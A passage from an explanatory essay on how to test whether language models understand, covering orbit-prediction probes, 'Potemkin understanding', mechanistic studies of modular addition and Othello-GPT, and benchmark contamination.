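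Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more robust to their own errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network received. With 100 positions, probes of the network's activations recovered 99.8 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's shape and about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. With only two, the probes recovered 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force, but recovered the ellipse's shape less well.

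The reason is that over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions supply everything except the acceleration, which depends on the sun's pull. With 100 positions the network can continue the curve instead.

So the failure in the original study was partly due to its design, and a general-purpose network can represent gravitational force. But Liu and colleagues gave their network a lot of help. Every sun in their simulations had the same mass, whereas the heaviest suns in the original study could be ten times as massive as the lightest. A network cannot work out from two positions how hard an unfamiliar sun pulls, so their method would need changes to work there. Their evidence also comes from probes, and nobody altered the network's representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed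 accordingly, as the Othello researchers did with discs.

The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the ones that represented force. On either account, an ellipse-fitting network understands a planet's path fairly well, but it doesn't understand gravity, because the shape of an ellipse does not specify what force acts on the planet. Chen and colleagues mention the view that Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

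Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three 2025 chatbots: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the forces at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt did not label these numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and one that can write and run code might find the pattern easily. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the model with its code would be a different S.

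### Correct definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o similarly stated a rule but failed to apply it when researchers asked it about rhyme. It correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

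Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, after Potemkin villages, façades built to suggest prosperity that wasn't there. They first explain why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

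They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that

if *f* is in F and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. That can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

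To find out how common this is, the researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed on 40 per cent of requests to produce an example, and on 40 per cent of requests to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. They also misjudged whether an example was genuine about 27 per cent of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 55 per cent because it is scaled so that guessing counts as 100 per cent.

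The weak point in Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. That is reasonable for haikus, which they use as an example, but less so for game theory, where plenty of students can define an equilibrium and then fail to find one. Some of the examples of bias came from Reddit posts by people wondering whether they were overreacting, and a reader who knows exactly what the sunk cost fallacy is could still be unsure whether a post contains it. The models' failure rates would mean much more if they were compared with those of people who had given the same definitions.

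Some failures may also have little to do with whether the model understands the concept. Language models process fragments of written words rather than sounds, which makes rhymes harder to judge. Chen and colleagues warn that poor performance can hide an ability that would appear under other conditions. This might explain a bad rhyme, but not a mistake about dominant strategies.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. They aren't needed for the argument that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

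Models can also be better at judging answers than at producing them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports on eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to newer ones such as GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 per cent of its verdicts on answers. For all eight, agreement was between 88 and 96 per cent. These figures may overstate the models' ability to judge, because a model that called every answer wrong would score well if most answers were wrong. Still, they are a reason to test defining, producing and judging separately.

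### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding inside the model. They think it consists of grasping connections, and they divide it into three tiers by what the model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different appearances of one thing | Patterns that respond to the thing in many forms and affect the output |
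| State-of-the-world understanding | Concepts, to form facts | Links such as the one from Michael Jordan to basketball; Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled understanding | Facts, under a general rule | A network that discovered a method for addition |

The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet is one of their examples of a concept. Another study found a more surprising pattern, for eyes, which responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in the typed face ":)", and computer code that draws eyes.

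Their best evidence for the top tier is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop, as on a clock face with 113 hours. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to almost 100 per cent.

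Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*a*/113, and adds two numbers by combining two rotations. It uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 when *c* is correct. The whole number *k* is how many times faster than normal the angle goes round the circle. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998, which is too close to 1. With k = 2, these neighbours score a little lower, but 69 and 70, on the far side of the loop, now score 0.998. The network uses five values of *k* and adds up the scores, so that only the right answer scores high on every circle.

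The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that this method had formed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place. A penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers.

This network can fairly be said to grasp the principle behind its sums. But it would also give 7 as the total of 60 apples and 60 apples, so T has to be addition on this particular loop, not arithmetic in general.

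### Many mechanisms at once

Most of what a large language model does is messier. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it also has narrow rules for particular squares, and neurons that track how long the game has lasted and make edge squares more likely near the end. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because a cruder method works well enough by then.

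Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a language model to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. When a person answers well across a whole subject, we usually assume that all the answers come from a single understanding of it. A model's good answers may come from a general principle, from many shortcuts, or from both at once. Even when the principle is present, the shortcuts can override it. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but the models are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

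People make that mistake too. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and that they try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. This describes a scientist at work better than it describes most of us on an ordinary day, but people can do it when it matters.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in a model's behaviour cannot reveal which kind of mechanism produced it, which seems too strong. A model that mixes mechanisms can still be reliable, as the five circles show, but users need to know which mechanism determines the answer when two of them would give different ones. Testers can find out by choosing cases where the shortcut and the principle lead to different answers, such as valid arguments with absurd premises, and twenty of these might reveal more than a thousand ordinary questions would.

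### Exams written for people

Chen and colleagues use the American bar exam as an example. A law graduate who does well has usually spent years studying cases and can handle cases that are not in the exam, so the score is good evidence of abilities the exam does not directly test. GPT-4, now a very old model, scored in the top 10 per cent without that background. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with a high score would do well on another exam of the same kind, but the score does not show that it would advise a client well.

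Even the forecast about similar exams is reliable only if the model was not trained on the questions. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that models' scores often drop when a harder test replaces an old one. Scores may drop because the new test is harder, or because the old test's questions were in the training data and inflated the earlier scores.

Tests designed for people can also be unfair to machines. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who complains that researchers compare AI systems with an idealised person and would prefer that they learn from research on animals. An experimenter can test whether a crow can count without requiring it to speak. A fair test for a language model would likewise use a format the model can handle. It would also vary details that a shortcut might depend on, such as names, wording and the order of the facts.

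None of this requires the model to work as a person does. Block thought it would be chauvinism to demand that of Martians, and the network that adds by rotation gives us good reason to agree. People don't add that way, but the method is general and the network really uses it, so the fact that it doesn't carry digits is not a good reason to deny that it understands addition.

A few sums will show whether a pupil has learned to carry, but a model that works in an unfamiliar way needs many more tests, including some on cases that no person would find difficult.

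How much more to require of a system depends partly on what it is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may be all that matters in a tool, while people who want a companion or a therapist may also care about its history and whether it has feelings.

### A sentence the model has just written

Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model writes to a user, "Your train arrives at 18:40 and the pharmacy closes at 18:30, so collect your prescription before you leave." Does the assistant understand what it has written?

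S could be the model alone, or the model with the timetable it consulted. T is what the sentence says about the two times and what follows from them. The reason the model wrote the sentence is a different target. A model can be wrong about that reason, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about how it added numbers, and still understand the sentence.

Asking for a paraphrase tests very little, for the same reason that asking for a definition does. A better test is to ask something the sentence does not answer, such as whether the user would still need to go before leaving if the pharmacy stayed open until seven, or if the train were five minutes early. A model that understands the sentence should drop the advice in the first case and keep it in the second. Its actions should also be consistent with the sentence. If the assistant can set reminders and sets one to visit the pharmacy at 18:45, the sentence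 has not influenced the action that mattered.

Researchers with access to the network could also look for a representation of which event comes first, reverse it as the Othello researchers reversed a disc, and see whether the advice, the answers to the follow-up questions and the reminder change. If all three changed together, they would depend on one representation, which would be about the strongest evidence of understanding possible on a model-based account. If only the advice changed, separate mechanisms would be producing the rest, and it would be more accurate to list what the model can do with the sentence than to say that it understands the sentence.

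Passing all these tests would not make the sentence true. If the model had made up the closing time, the user would still make an unnecessary trip, even if the model understood its own sentence perfectly.
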